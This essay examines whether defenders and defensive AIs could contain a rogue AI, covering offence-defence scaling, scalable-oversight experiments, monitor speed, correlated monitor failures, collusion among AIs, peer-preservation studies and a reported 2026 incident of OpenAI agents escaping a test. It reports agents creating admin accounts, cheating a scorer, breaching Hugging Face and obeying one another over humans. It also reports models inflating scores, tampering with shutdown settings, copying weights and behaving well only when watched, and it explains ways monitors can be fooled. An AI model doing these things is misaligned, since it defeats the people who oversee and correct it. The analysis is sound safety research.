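The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to stop each unit of an attacker's effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, an army that needs $3 million worth of forces to defeat $1 million worth of defences might need more or less than $6 million to defeat $2 million worth.

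Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is of little use, because an attacker can go around it. Doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as effective. The German army exploited such a gap in the Second World War. France had not extended the Maginot Line, its string of fortifications, along the Belgian border, and cost was a significant reason. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might well have benefited more.

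Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at low levels of spending because it gets better at finding gaps, but the defender benefits at high levels because it starts to run out of gaps to close.

For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently and equally well. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones the defender missed.

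| Share of the flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

If AI improves both sides' searches from 10% to 99%, the defender ends up much safer but goes through a more dangerous period first. Scher and colleagues expect such a period for critical infrastructure. They accept that defenders may eventually be able to secure all of it, but think AI systems able to attack it will probably exist before other AI systems have finished the repairs.

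*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations with outdated security, notes that the favourable result also assumes companies will invest in security. In the example above, if the attacker finds 90% of the flaws while the defender still finds only 10%, the attacker can use 81 flaws. So a rogue AI could succeed against a neglected water company even if the best-defended banks were almost impossible to break into.

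Some kinds of attack may never reach the stage that favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the conditions for it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable AI might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker AI. A majority with better AI could still lose in such a case, because finding the cure is harder than designing the agent.

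A newer model, from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), casts some doubt on the favourable result for cyberattacks too. In this model, AI both strengthens an attacker's attacks and helps it erode the defender's AI. This erosion matters more when the defender relies more on AI, so a defender that starts with an advantage can lose some of it as its own investment grows. Whether it does also depends on costs and on how each side responds to the other. This is a reason to keep some defences that don't depend on AI, such as offline backups.

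### When one breach is enough

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders must secure many weak points and an attacker needs to breach only one. Suppose a rogue AI attacks 1,000 targets and each has a 99.9% chance of holding. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise it to 99%, the defenders would have to make each target about a hundred times less likely to fail.

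Real targets often share software, so an attack that breaches one may breach others. If all 1,000 ran the same program and nothing else affected the outcome, they would all hold 99.9% of the time and all fall the other 0.1%. A breach would be much less likely than if the targets failed independently, but far more damaging.

Defenders can also put several barriers in front of each target, so that an attacker must get through all of them before being detected. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach depends heavily on which side is faster. In the simplified version below, the attacker must win ten separate races against detection, one for each barrier. If detection is twice as fast as getting through a barrier, the attacker has a one-in-three chance of winning each race.

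| Speed of detection | Chance that one attack succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as the attacker | 1 in 59,049 | 2% |
| As fast as the attacker | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| Half as fast as the attacker | 1 in 58 | Almost 100% |

Defenders can slow an attack by requiring human approval before risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave a network, and locking an account after a few failed logins. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid triggering an alarm.

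One breach matters a great deal when nobody can reverse its effects. If a rogue AI releases a pathogen or causes the launch of a nuclear missile, successful defenses at 999 other sites don't undo the harm. Theft of a model's weights is similar, because the victim can't get every copy back. But a rogue AI that enters one company's network usually hasn't gained anything permanent. Hugging Face, for example, shut OpenAI's agents out within days. The intruder may still get a password that helps it enter another network, so the defenders need to remove the intruder before it can use that password.

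*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses how a defender should divide its money between preventing a breach and recovering from one. Better protection makes a breach less likely but doesn't shorten it, while a faster response makes a long breach less likely. In the model, the defender should put all additional money into response when attacks are very cheap, and invest in both when attacks cost somewhat more. Investing in both can also reduce the cost of deterring an attacker entirely, from 3.40 units to 2.58 in one comparison.

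AI is likely to make many attacks easy to carry out, so the model supports spending heavily on recovery. That advice suits hospitals and banks, which can restore their systems from backups, but not a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens, which has to prevent the first breach.

### The case against relying on good AIs

Scott Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, rejected the argument of OpenAI's founders because he thought they should worry less about Dr. Evil than about Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first and doesn't care about safety. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race against a careful Dr. Good by skipping the years of testing she does before turning an AI on. If Dr. Good has published her discoveries, Dr. Amoral can use those too, so "the most careless person in the world" decides how fast AI develops.

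Even if most people are good, most AIs may not be, because an AI's behaviour depends on how well its developers trained and tested it. A well-meaning developer in a hurry can still produce a dangerous AI. If carelessness saves time, the most capable AI at any moment may also be among the least reliable.

Alexander says his argument rests on two assumptions. One is that powerful AIs will be hard to control, so it makes little sense to discuss who will "use" them. The other is a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in ability. He imagines an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and far smarter than any human by 1 February. To show that small improvements can have large effects, he notes that evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but humans went from spears to nuclear weapons in tens of thousands of years. If one AI improved that quickly, everyone else's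 AIs would be obsolete before they could respond.

He concedes that the founders' strategy makes the most sense if AI improves slowly. People would then probably have many AIs of roughly equal ability, and time to adjust them until they cooperated. So far, AI has developed more like this. Progress has been very fast, but it has taken years, and no company has pulled so far ahead that its competitors' AIs no longer matter.

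In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steve Byrnes argues that even without a sudden jump, powerful good AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) He argues that attack may be easier than defence, that resources are limited, and that people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

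The point about trust applies even when most AGIs are good. Suppose a defensive AI concludes that it must shut down a region's data centres within an hour to stop a rogue AI. Officials can't check its reasoning in that time. If they wait, the rogue may spread. If they have agreed in advance to let the defensive AI act without approval, they depend on it completely, and a mistake or hidden flaw in it could cause a disaster. This resembles Dai's game of chess, except that the person also doesn't know whether their own AI is on their side.

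Byrnes sees only drastic solutions. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or let friendly AGIs defend the world without remaining under human control. A first AGI disaster might also persuade people to build an enormous defence system. He thinks all of these are unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively. In the reader poll about strategy-stealing, Byrnes gave it 20%.

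Bengio takes a position between these two and Altman's. He agrees that a large and varied set of safe AIs should help against a rogue AI of similar intelligence. But he fears that somebody will find a better algorithm, run it on computers that already exist, and get an AI far more intelligent than any other. He also doubts that existing computer security is ready, because it is designed to stop one carefully written piece of malicious code at a time, and an AI could launch a huge variety of programs at once.

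### The case for the defenders

Defenders start with an advantage because a rogue AI that escapes from a company will usually be identical or very similar to a model the company still has. Unless the rogue improves itself, the company can use its own model to predict what the rogue will try, and may already be testing a better one. Bengio expects that groups building dangerous AI in secret will probably have less money and fewer leading scientists than legitimate projects, which would also help defenders stay ahead.

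They also have more computers, which is especially useful before an attack. In the example with 100 flaws, if the defender finds 99% of them and the rogue finds 50%, the rogue finds an average of only 0.5 flaws that the defender missed. A company can search its own software for months, with access to the code and the people who wrote it. The rogue may have to search from outside while hiding its activity and looking for computers to run on.

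Legal authority lets defenders openly get court orders and seize servers, whereas a rogue AI has to steal or deceive to get similar access. But the law also limits defenders, who generally can't break into someone else's computer even to remove a rogue AI from it. A rogue AI can ignore such laws and cross national borders, where the defenders' authority ends. Legal authority therefore helps defenders most inside the company or country where the rogue AI started.

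Finally, defenders can prepare, partly by limiting which breaches are possible. They can disconnect the most dangerous equipment from networks and require several people to approve its use. Bengio suggests making it harder to order synthetic biological materials without registering as a trusted person. An AI that had designed a pathogen would then also have to deceive a supplier. With such measures, an attack requires several steps instead of a single irreversible breach, and someone could notice it at each step.

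These advantages are a strong reason to expect defenders to contain a rogue AI that is about as capable as their own systems. They answer Byrnes less well, because he doubts that people would use their advantages in time. Owning more computers doesn't help a company that never searches for its flaws. The advantages also don't help much against an attack that has no good defence.

### How suddenly could one system pull ahead?

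Altman and Musk's argument depends on there being many AIs of similar strength, and Christiano's depends on people's AIs being about as good at gaining influence as the rogue. Both arguments would fail if one system became vastly better than the rest. A rogue with 1% of the world's computers would match everyone else immediately if it used each one 99 times as effectively as they did. To catch up within a year by growth alone, it would have to multiply its resources about 119-fold if everyone else's grew 20%.

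Alexander assumes a leap of this size could happen within weeks. Bengio thinks a single discovery could cause one and that people should plan for the possibility, though he doesn't predict it. He wants international organisations to develop the most powerful systems, and a committee to decide what to ask each new one during its first tests. If the leap happened there, the most capable AI in the world would at least start out with careful developers.

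Optimists about defence assume that each advance will be small enough for defenders to study it and repair the defences it threatens before the next one arrives. Progress can still be fast, provided the repairs are too. In the Palisade experiments, one Anthropic model rarely managed to copy an AI onto another server, while a model only nine months newer usually did. That change was gradual compared with Alexander's cow, but a hospital that reviewed its security once a year could have missed all of it.

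## Could defensive AIs keep up with a more capable rogue?

To stop a rogue AI, defenders have to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. The rogue can keep working until they finish the last step. A monitor's speed therefore helps little if it reads an agent's log in a second but nobody sees its alert until the next morning.

| Step | What AI does faster than people | What still waits for a person |
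|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Reads every command as an agent works | Connecting the monitor to the system in the first place |
| Understanding | Sorts through transcripts too long for anyone to read | Judging whether an odd pattern is dangerous |
| Deciding | Recommends a response at once | Authority to stop an expensive run or cut off a service |
| Acting | Pauses a run or cancels a password within seconds | Rebuilding systems, and repairing software that other people own |

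Even within one company, responding to a rogue AI can take days. OpenAI began stopping its hacking test soon after the alert of 19 July 2026. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work on that family of models, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use.

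### Can a weaker AI oversee a stronger one?

A company may have to guard its newest model with an older, less capable one that it trusts more. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the overseer's chances of success fall as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play both the overseer, which they called the Guard, and its opponent, the Houdini.

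They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Ratings go up with wins and down with losses, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400)).

If the two ratings are equal, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. If the Guard is 400 points behind, its chance is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. In chess, 400 points is roughly the gap between a strong club player and a grandmaster.

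| Guard's deficit | Chance that the Guard wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A Guard whose general rating is 400 points below its opponent's has a 9% chance of winning only if general ability helps both sides equally and neither has a built-in advantage. Engels and colleagues tested four games that did not meet both conditions.

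| Game | The Guard's job | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side after hearing two debaters | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
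| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

The Debate figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The Wargames figure is close to the formula's 9% only by coincidence, because that game was not evenly balanced.

These percentages are estimates for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. In an even game, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 lowers the chance of success, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed only about 6% of the time. If the game favours the Guard by 400 points, a single step across the whole gap succeeds 50% of the time. Splitting it raises the chance to about 58%, because each smaller step succeeds 76% of the time. Intermediate guards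 therefore help only when the task already favours the overseer.

Some results favored defenders. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped Guards but barely helped Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder for the Guard to detect. Companies might be able to choose forms of oversight in which extra capability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

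The experiment is still very different from a real escape. The researchers told the models to play the villain, and a model that role-plays an escape well may be bad at carrying one out. They estimated the nested figures from lines fitted to single matches, assuming that one step doesn't affect the next. The players included models such as GPT-4o, which were much weaker than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the trends may not continue.

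A real monitor also gets more than one chance to catch an attack. If the attack took ten steps and the monitor had an independent 9% chance of catching each, it would catch at least one about 61% of the time. But the steps often have something in common, and a monitor that misses the first may miss the rest for the same reason.

Repetition can also work against the defenders. If each round of oversight carries a 1% risk of permanently losing control, then by Engels and colleagues' formula the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 rounds. A company that ran one round a month would reach that point in under six years.

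Two papers from May 2026 follow up on this work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares a weak judge's performance after hearing a debate, after hearing one adviser, and with only the answer. As its title indicates, debate helped the judge score a stronger model's answers, which is more encouraging than a figure close to guessing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a method with formal guarantees for overseeing agents while they work, using a statistical technique that sets limits from past cases. Such guarantees usually assume that future cases will resemble past ones, and a new kind of rogue AI might not.

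### OpenAI's test in hindsight

At the time of the July incident, OpenAI had AI monitors reading its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the hacking tests. It later tested its monitors on the incident and says the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

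In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also tried the "auto-review" system that it offers to customers, in which a second model examines risky commands before they run. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. These results suggest that OpenAI could have noticed the agents using the AIs it already had, if it had switched them on.

The test is weaker evidence than a live one would be, because hindsight can make an attack easier to spot. OpenAI says that, for its review of past runs, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, but the next incident may look different. Replaying one known attack also reveals little about how often the monitor would raise false alarms in an ordinary week. And the agents in July were not reacting to the monitor, although they had spent days trying to fool a scorer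 they had read about.

A better test would use simulated incidents the monitor's designers had never seen, mixed with ordinary work, and count both the catches and the false alarms.

Detection alone would not have been enough. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. For example, the alert of 27 June did not stop the run.

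Like OpenAI, the UK's AISI had left tests unwatched. In August it reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including real-time monitoring of tests.

### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI's new rules mostly concern the third step, deciding. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this covers both training runs and tests.

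In June the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff stop a run if they are unsure whether it should continue.

An agent could still have up to an hour before anyone stopped it. Stopping it within an hour would probably have been soon enough in July, when the agents' break-in at Hugging Face ran from the 11th to the 13th, but may be too slow for a more capable rogue that needs only one password or one file. OpenAI is therefore working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

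False alarms are the main difficulty with that goal. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a day and ten do something dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise nine real alarms and about 100 false ones. If each took half an hour to check, staff would spend about 55 hours a day on them and would soon get used to finding nothing wrong. Shutting down flagged agents automatically would avoid this work but stop about 100 harmless runs a day.

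An AI company might accept a system that sometimes switches itself off by mistake, because it can restart a test the next morning. A hospital or a power company can't accept that as easily. Automatic shutdown is therefore easiest to justify inside the companies that build the models, which is also where it could stop a rogue AI earliest.

### What monitors can miss

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning work only while that reasoning is informative. Fortune notes research, including some from Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe its motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning.

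Evidence from AISI suggests that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested advanced models before their release and found that many of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If this continues, a monitor that does well today could do worse on next year's models.

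Developers can also monitor signals other than what a model writes. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes a newer OpenAI system that checks a model's internal activity at every token. The system uses roughly 20% more computing power, and OpenAI has made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. A company under pressure from competitors might be tempted to cut back on this monitoring.

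OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls. Three independent checks that each miss 30% of attacks would together miss only 2.7%. Three copies of the same monitor would do much worse, because they would tend to miss the same attacks.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Cybersecurity gives a better idea of how AI defence works at scale, because thousands of organisations already use AI to look for flaws in their software. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models for this purpose. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (IAPS, 2026) calls it a "differential access program" because defenders get the model before the general public.

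Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the first of these models, Mythos Preview. It distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it (working out how to use it to break in). On about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measured exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The improvement in finding flaws was harder to judge. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate, but Glasswing had also included up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's clearest benefits to defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered most.

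A flaw that a defender has found remains dangerous until somebody repairs it. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in a free program for reading medical images. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and tell the program's maintainers, often volunteers, who then have to write a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Then every hospital that uses the program has to install it. Releasing the repair can also show attackers where the flaw is, so a hospital that delays may be in more danger than it was before the release.

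Anthropic (2026) gives these counts on its public dashboard for its work on open-source software, as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a firm reported it to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
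| Maintainers released a repair | 629 |
| Users installed the repair | Unknown |

The AI found vulnerabilities much faster than people could do the remaining work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

Critics find even fewer repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual reports, only 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 4,866 flaws sent to maintainers had no recorded fix. The dashboard shows more repairs than the ledger, and its total rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months, so repairs may not have stalled as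 badly as the ledger suggests. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already complained of a similar mismatch in September. By either count, the great majority of reported flaws remained open.

The backlog has also grown. Openwall (2026), a security project, quoted the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. By November they had repaired 12% of reported flaws, up from 6%, but the number unrepaired had risen from 1,499 to 4,458.

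Skipping human review gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Unreviewed findings can therefore slow defenders down, because volunteers spend time on false reports that they could have used to repair real flaws.

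Some defenders are doing much better. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public figures cover only open-source software, so they leave out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can make to their own products. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many repairs as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These claims come from Anthropic and its partners, but they are plausible because large companies have paid staff and control their own code. The main constraint seems to be a shortage of people with the time and authority to make repairs, and money could relieve some of that shortage.

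A rogue AI doesn't have this bottleneck, because it doesn't need a maintainer's agreement and can check whether a flaw is real by trying to break in.

### How long is the defenders' head start?

The most capable models are usually closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and can withdraw access. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. If closed models are several months ahead, defenders can use them to find and fix the flaws that open models will soon be able to find. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

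A head start of a few months is short compared with the time repairs take. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers repaired 532 of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, or a little over three a day. At that pace, repairing the 4,458 still open would take almost four years. Many of those are probably minor or mistaken, and defenders would repair the worst ones first. But even if only a quarter needed repair, the work would take about 11 months, which is longer than the head start.

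If someone stole the model's weights, the defenders' head start would end immediately, because the thief would have the same model. A closed model's head start also doesn't help organisations that can't get access to the model. Some organisations with access to the best models and the repairs will still take a year to install them.

Defenders have no such head start against a closed model that goes rogue inside the company that built it. The main model behind the July attack was unreleased, so Hugging Face could not have used it to prepare. OpenAI could have used it to search its own network beforehand, and now plans to have its models test its defences continuously. It can also hold back the next model until its defences are ready. In August, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, which it said significantly set back its research.

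## Would defensive AIs stay loyal to people?

An AI strong enough to stop a rogue AI could still fail the people who rely on it. It might share the blind spots of all the other defensive AIs, so that they all miss the same attack. It might notice the attack and help the rogue. Or it might pursue an aim of its own, using the access people gave it for defence. These dangers call for different precautions. A second defensive AI can catch attacks that the first misses by mistake, but if the first has sided with the rogue, it may try to recruit the second.

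### Guards that fail together

Suppose a company has three monitors check every agent, and each monitor misses 10% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same case 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But suppose 30% of each monitor's failures have a common cause, such as a type of attack that never appeared in anyone's training data. All three monitors miss those cases, which make up 3% of all dangerous cases. The other failures rarely coincide and add only about 0.04%. The company therefore misses about 3% of dangerous cases, thirty times as many as it would if the failures were independent.

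Engineers call this common-cause failure. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out almost all the emergency generators, which were supposed to back one another up.

| Number of monitors | Cases missed if failures are independent | Cases missed if 10% of failures have a common cause | Cases missed if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
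| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

If 30% of monitor failures have a common cause, going from three monitors to five barely reduces the number of misses. Making the three monitors less alike, so that only 10% of failures have a common cause, removes nearly two-thirds of the misses.

AIs are likely to be alike because developers train them on much the same web pages, set them similar tasks, and sometimes use one model's output to train another. Monitors that are copies of one model with different instructions have the same weights, so an attack that the model can't recognise may get past all of them. Copies can also come up with the same ideas. METR found that two agents in OpenAI's July hacking test invented personal mailboxes for their message board within about five hours of each other, apparently independently. Agents in the test also often understood messages that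 seemed too cryptic to make sense on their own, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them.

The 3% figure also depends on attacks arising at random. A rogue AI running on the same model as its monitor could test disguises on itself and use whichever one worked, so the monitors would face the rare case that they all miss.

The independent controls that OpenAI recommends should therefore go beyond AI monitors and include simpler measures, such as unplugging a network cable, that don't have a language model's blind spots.

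### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Collusion is unauthorised cooperation between AIs against the people who run them. If very capable AIs would always collude, there would be little point in having one check another. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that designers can readily prevent collusion, and he restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. His argument concerns systems that answer questions with superhuman skill and that people don't need to trust individually.

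Suppose one AI proposes a repair to a bank's software and hides a backdoor in it. Five other AIs review the repair. They come from different developers, can't message one another, and are scored on the faults they find. The backdoor survives only if all five keep quiet. If each has a 50% chance of exposing it and they decide independently, all five keep quiet about 3% of the time. Five copies of one AI that always made the same choice would keep quiet half the time.

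Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. OpenAI's agents in July met nearly all of those that make it easier.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | OpenAI's agents in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that must take part | There are few | There are many | About 1,200 used the board |
| A single defector | Makes little difference | Ruins the plan | Could leave without stopping the rest |
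| Background | They share a history and goals | They have different training and opposing roles | About 95% ran on one model, and they had similar tasks |
| Communication | Any AI can reach any other | Messages go through a few fixed channels | Anyone could post on the board |
| Decisions | They repeat, and others can see them | Each AI decides once, unseen | They worked together for days |
| Knowledge of the situation | They share it | Each knows only its own part | They shared notes and files |

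The incident is therefore weak evidence against the arrangement Drexler recommends, though it shows that large numbers alone don't prevent collusion. He argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to choose conditions that make collusion harder. For example, competing proposals produce better answers, and critics with different training catch more errors. He also claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so the failure of one arrangement doesn't refute his claim.

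The usual reply is that such arrangements won't restrain AIs far more intelligent than their designers. Twenty of them might each work out how the others reason, and so be able to cooperate without exchanging a message. People couldn't join this agreement, because they can't predict the AIs' reasoning well enough to know whether the AIs would keep to it.

AIs with different goals might still plot together against people. Suppose an AI values complete control of the world at 100 units, sharing control equally with one partner at 50, and the reward for exposing a plot at 10. It then does better on average by joining the plot than by exposing it if it thinks the plot has more than a 20% chance of success. Two AIs that want quite different worlds could both make this calculation.

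Drexler replies that nobody has shown this would happen under every possible arrangement, and that without such an argument, people are neglecting a promising approach. Designers can also change the calculation by raising the reward for exposing a plot or by making success depend on more participants. And it applies only to an AI that wants control, which a system trained only to answer questions may not.

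Drexler seems to have the better argument for AIs near present abilities, because these AIs make frequent mistakes and would struggle to predict what an unfamiliar system will do. Neither side has direct evidence about vastly superhuman AIs.

### Experiments on models that protect other models

In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues reported that models sometimes resist the shutdown of another AI, which they call "peer-preservation". According to *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, the original study gave eight leading models routine office tasks that also decided another AI's fate. In one, the model graded 20 of the other AI's answers, which were bad enough to earn a failing mark and trigger that AI's shutdown. In another, the model had to move files off a server that was about to close, but only those updated in 2025 or later. The server also held the other AI's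 weights, which dated from 2024 and so were not supposed to be moved.

The models also received a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10 that described how well they had worked with the other AI in the past.

According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models inflated scores, tampered with shutdown settings and copied weights to other servers to protect other AI models. Some fudged the scores only when they thought nobody was watching. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist involved in the study, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other AI. Some models, especially two of Anthropic's, instead openly refused the task on ethical grounds, which also gets in the operator's way but lets the operator know about it.

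The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and trust score. In most scenarios, it confirmed that models protect a trusted partner more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it ran Gemini again with the same set-up. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large with 50 runs on each side, so the model behind Google's interface may have changed. A company's test of its monitor's loyalty might therefore no longer apply a few months later.

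The replication also tested whether this was loyalty among AIs. It replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and the four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This makes it less likely that the models were siding with AIs against people, and more likely that they were generally reluctant to harm a colleague. The result is only partly reassuring, because an AI that covers for its colleagues would be a bad guard whatever its reasons.

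Training may change the kind of misconduct more than the amount. The researchers followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. Between the first stage and the last, its rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but its rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. The combined rate of all four kinds of misconduct fell only from 16.3% to 15.1%. This is one small model, but a developer who tested only for copied weights would have thought the training had worked.

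anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* calls this behaviour the default for leading models, not a bug. That goes too far, because the office jobs were invented and, as the replication acknowledges, its experiments measured how often models protected the other AI but not why. Some cases may be plain incompetence. Within one family of Chinese models, the smaller ones generally protected the other AI more, and the smallest often forgot to look up its history with that AI until the researchers added a reminder.

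Incompetence doesn't explain the misbehaviour of Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model. According to an AI classifier, Kimi's written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification in 99% of the runs in which it misbehaved. The experiments are good evidence that a model can favour an AI it is supposed to judge, and that a friendly working history makes this more likely, but they are not a reliable guide to how often it would happen in a real company.

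### How the July agents treated one another

Some of OpenAI's agents went further than inflating a score and risked failing their own tasks to help other agents. They were trying to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had finished. A volunteer could leave behind a small program that reported to the message board when the scorer opened a certain file. The volunteer would learn nothing from the report, since its own run would be over, and a fault in the program could make the volunteer fail its task.

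Some agents sought out others with little computing budget left and pressed them to take part in risky experiments. One agent agreed to crash its own target program, tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in when another urged it to keep its promise. In its reasoning, it weighed a "gut" wish to keep its remaining budget against "continuity and fairness". Another agent got permission for a similar experiment only on condition that it accept "permadeath".

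This was less altruistic than it sounds, because many volunteers had already seen their answer by cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. The agent that invented the reporting program deleted its own copy minutes before finishing because it decided that the risk to its task was too great.

The agents' obedience to one another is more worrying for containment. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but paused because its instructions covered only the test's target. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, although no human had authorised anything. The first agent then wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

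The board came to replace human authority in other ways. An agent that spotted a private key in logs asked the board for urgent containment instead of asking a person. Another announced that it would carry out a risky plan unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

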